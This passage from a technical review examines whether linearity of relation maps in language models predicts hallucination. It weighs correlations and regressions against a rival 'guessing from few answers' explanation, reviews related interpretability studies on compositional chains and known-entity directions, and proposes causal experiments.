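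where cos is the cosine similarity. The score is high if the map brings the subject's vector much closer in direction to the object's. Across 28 relations, it had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with faithfulness.

The table shows how often each model hallucinated, averaged over the 15 relations, and how strongly a relation's hallucination rate correlated with its linearity. The last column gives the same correlation with a translation in place of the affine map.

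| Model | Hallucination rate | Correlation, affine map | Correlation, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Models hallucinated more on the more linear relations, as predicted. The correlation was 0.90 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.58 in one with 123 billion parameters, so it doesn't disappear with size. It was 0.81 in the version of Llama without chat training.

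With only 15 relations, the exact correlations are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the relations, the 95% interval for Gemma ran from 0.19 to 0.95. No single relation produces the result, though, since every correlation stayed above 0.5 when any one relation was left out. Controlling for question length and for how realistic the invented names look made little difference.

The results in the last column fit poorly with the proposed mechanism. A translation predicts hallucination about as well as the full map does, and better in Llama, although translations reproduce models' answers less well. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on the matrix W, which is the part that would turn a particular subject into a particular object.

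The prompt also strongly affects how often the models hallucinate. Without the request for a short phrase, Llama hallucinated only 0.1% of the time, too rarely for a meaningful correlation, while the other three models still showed correlations of 0.66 to 0.80. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" unless they knew the answer, hallucinations fell to 3.9% in Mistral and to almost zero in the rest. A linear relation may make it easier for a model to invent an answer, but the model can still decline to give one.

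### Wrong answers about real subjects

Lu and colleagues also collected 13,960 wrong answers to questions about real subjects from the same 15 relations. They used Gemini to judge whether each was at least the right kind of answer, such as an occupation when the question asked for one. "Fashion designer" counted as an occupation, but an executive post at the publisher Condé Nast did not count as a position in a sport.

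Overall, 81% of the wrong answers were of the right kind. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 in the four models. This fits the idea that a map leads to the right region of the vector space even when it misses the object.

The labels are less reliable here than for invented subjects. In a sample of 120 answers, human annotators agreed with Gemini 87% of the time on whether an answer was of the right kind. One answer that failed was "None", to a question about someone's university, which could mean that the person attended none or that the model was declining to name one. In a separate check, Gemini judged only whether the answer named something publicly documented, without seeing the correct object. The correlations with linearity were nearly the same, from 0.73 to 0.76.

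### Guessing from a short list

A simpler explanation for both findings may be the number of possible answers. There are only a few continents, for example, so a model can easily guess one, and almost any guess will be the right kind of answer. Linear maps also tend to do better on relations with few possible answers. The correlation could therefore appear even if the model never uses anything like the map.

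The linearity score, Δcos, may favour such relations. Suppose the only two objects have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). A map that ignores the subject and always outputs their average, (3, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with both. If the subjects' own vectors have a similarity of 0.30 with the objects, this map scores 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The real maps' average scores over 28 relations lie between 0.53 and 0.71. Because Δcos compares the map with using no map, it can't distinguish a map that uses information about the subject from one that always outputs a well-chosen constant.

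Lu and colleagues tested the rival explanation with regressions on all 60 combinations of model and relation. Each regression controlled for one property of the relation's true objects and for overall differences between models. The table shows how much of the variation in hallucination rates each regression explained (adjusted R²) before and after they added linearity.

| Property held fixed | Without linearity | With linearity | p-value for linearity |
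|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common object | 52% | 65% | below 0.001 |
| Normalised entropy | 52% | 65% | below 0.001 |
| Number of distinct objects (log) | 58% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Effective number of objects (log) | 61% | 65% | 0.09 |

Normalised entropy measures how evenly a relation's subjects are spread over its objects, regardless of how many objects there are. It equals 1 whether a relation has two equally common objects or 500. The effective number of objects also depends on how many there are, so it would be 2 in the first case and 500 in the second. This makes it the most relevant control for guessing. With this control, linearity adds only about 3 percentage points, which is no longer statistically significant. The result for wrong answers about real subjects also falls just short of significance (p = 0.053).

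Lu and colleagues put more weight on a regression that controls for both the share of the most common object and normalised entropy, in which linearity remains highly significant. They call this their strongest two-variable control, but without linearity the two variables explain only 52% of the variation, less than the effective number does alone. These variables mostly leave out the number of possible answers, which is what the rival explanation is about.

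The p-values are probably too low as well, because the regressions treat the 60 points as independent even though each relation appears four times, once per model, with the same set of true objects. The controls make it unlikely that one dominant answer explains the correlation. They don't show whether linearity matters beyond the number of answers, and 15 relations may be too few to separate the two effects.

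### Does the invented answer come from the subject?

If a map produces the invented object, the answer should depend on the subject's hidden state. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence for real subjects by blocking attention to the subject's tokens. For 7,381 of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers, blocking changed the output probabilities no more than it did for the average correct answer. Wrong answers of this kind made up 94% of all responses about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views.

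That threshold is generous, because many correct answers presumably fall below their own average too. But Cheang and colleagues also found that, for wrong answers in this group, the subject contributed less through attention and the final hidden states varied less between subjects, so much of the answer seems to come from the question's wording.

The question alone can supply the type of answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that, in four model architectures, information about the relation starts to determine the output at an earlier layer than information about the subject. In an affine map Ws + b, the constant b would then contribute most of the output for an unknown subject, and Ws would add little. That would also explain why a translation predicts hallucination as well as the full map does. The constant can more easily make one answer the top prediction when it favours continents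 than when it favours people's names, because there are thousands of possible names.

Training can make such guesses worthwhile. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that as questions become less familiar, a fine-tuned model drifts towards a "blind guess", the response that would have done best on its unfamiliar training examples regardless of the question. In one experiment with Llama 2, they rewarded a correct answer with 2 points, a wrong answer with −3 and an abstention with 0. If a guess is right with probability p, its expected reward is

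2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 0.6. For a relation where one object is right 74% of the time, the best blind policy is to answer. For CEOs, where a guess is almost never right, the best policy is to abstain. A model that learned to estimate these odds would hallucinate more on relations with concentrated answers, whether or not they were linear. Kang and colleagues gave every question in a task the same rewards and did not compare relations, so this remains a possible explanation of the SyntHal results rather than a demonstrated one.

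### From one answer to another

Linear maps can also connect a model's answers to two questions about the same subject. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025), Peng, An and colleagues fitted maps from a model's scores for cities after "X lives in the city of" to its scores for countries after "X lives in the country of". They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a new city for some X and checked whether its answer for the country changed to match.

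The update carried over in 53.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. From CEO to company, where the linear fit was much weaker, only 4.3% of updates carried over. The map also helped explain particular mistakes. Training the model on "Indianapolis" made it answer "India", and the map had given Indianapolis a larger weight for India than for the USA. But a good linear fit was not enough for updates to carry over correctly. For sums such as X + 1 and X + 2, the scores were even more strongly correlated, yet none did, because the map mostly copied the same number.

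*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies questions that chain two relations without stating the first answer. For example, given the film *Cape Fear*, the model must produce 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born. The prompt contains ten solved examples of titles and years but never mentions directors. The 18 tasks include other factual chains, arithmetic, and translating a word's opposite.

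Models often fail such chains even when they can answer each step separately. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed between 20% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. To see how it succeeded in the other cases, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the unembedding to hidden states at every layer and looked for the intermediate answer. When the task was to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite clearly appeared first, but when it was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear.

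They compared this with how well a single step maps the average of the subject's token vectors, before any layer has processed them, to the final answer's unembedding vector. In the latest version of the paper, that step is a translation, which adds a fixed vector. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, the better the translation fitted, the less visible the intermediate answer was, with an r² of 0.65 (a correlation of about −0.81). In four other Llama and OLMo models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. With a full linear map instead, r² averaged 0.53 over the five models and was as low as 0.28 in one.

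Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret this to mean that models skip the intermediate step when a linear map leads directly from the input to the final answer. For factual chains, such a map seems implausible, because the vectors for "Cape" and "Fear" can hardly encode when Scorsese was born, and the earlier experiments on enrichment suggest that such facts appear only after several layers. They measure the fit by cosine similarity rather than by correct answers, so it may be high only because the final answers resemble one another. They also use only the first token of each answer, which for 1942 is "194" in Llama 3, so the birth years of most directors reduce to about a dozen possible answers.

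Another of their results fits this alternative. The fit of the second step, from director to birth year, predicted the absence of the intermediate answer nearly as well as the fit of the direct route did (r² of 0.51). The fit of the first step, from film to director, predicted almost nothing (0.02). Of the three, only the direct route and the second step have the same final answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick report no control for the number or similarity of the answers.

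Failing to decode an intermediate answer is also weak evidence that the model didn't compute one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. Applying the unembedding at the phrase that refers to the intermediate entity without naming it put that entity among the top ten tokens at most 0.1% of the time in the layers examined. Khandelwal and Pavlick's r² dropped to 0.30 when they used a different decoding method.

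They did find causal evidence that a visible intermediate answer can affect the model's output. They took a hidden state from a prompt where the model had to translate a word's opposite into one language, and inserted it into a prompt with a different word and target language. The output shifted towards the first word's opposite, in the second prompt's target language. The effects were smaller in the tasks about products and companies, and smaller still where the intermediate answer had not been visible.

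### Experiments that could show causation

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) show how to test hallucination causally. They found one direction in Gemma 2's hidden states that is active for names the model recognises and another that is active for names it doesn't. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar subjects, and removing that direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a nonexistent athlete. They used random directions as a control.

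One could intervene on a relation's map in the same way. For an invented landmark that the model places in a country, one would delete from the landmark's hidden state the directions that the map mainly uses. The control would be to delete equally large components that the map ignores. If only the first deletion makes the model refuse or name a different country, the answer depends on those directions. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question.

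This would still not show that linearity makes some relations more prone to hallucination than others. To test that, researchers would have to change a relation's linearity while keeping its possible answers the same. They could start with the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, where linear maps worked when the subjects' vectors were learned but not when they were frozen, even with the same kind of random facts. They could train both kinds of network to equal accuracy, teach them to answer "don't know" for some unfamiliar subjects, and test them on new ones. If Lu and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the networks with learned vectors should invent more answers.

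For chained questions, the corresponding experiment would vary how often the training text pairs films directly with their directors' birth years, while keeping the facts and the set of years the same. Researchers would first check that more pairing makes the direct route from film to year more linear. They would then replace each model's internal representation of one director with that of another. If linearity determines which route a model uses, the model that rarely saw direct pairs should answer with the new director's birth year, while the model that saw many should still give the original year.
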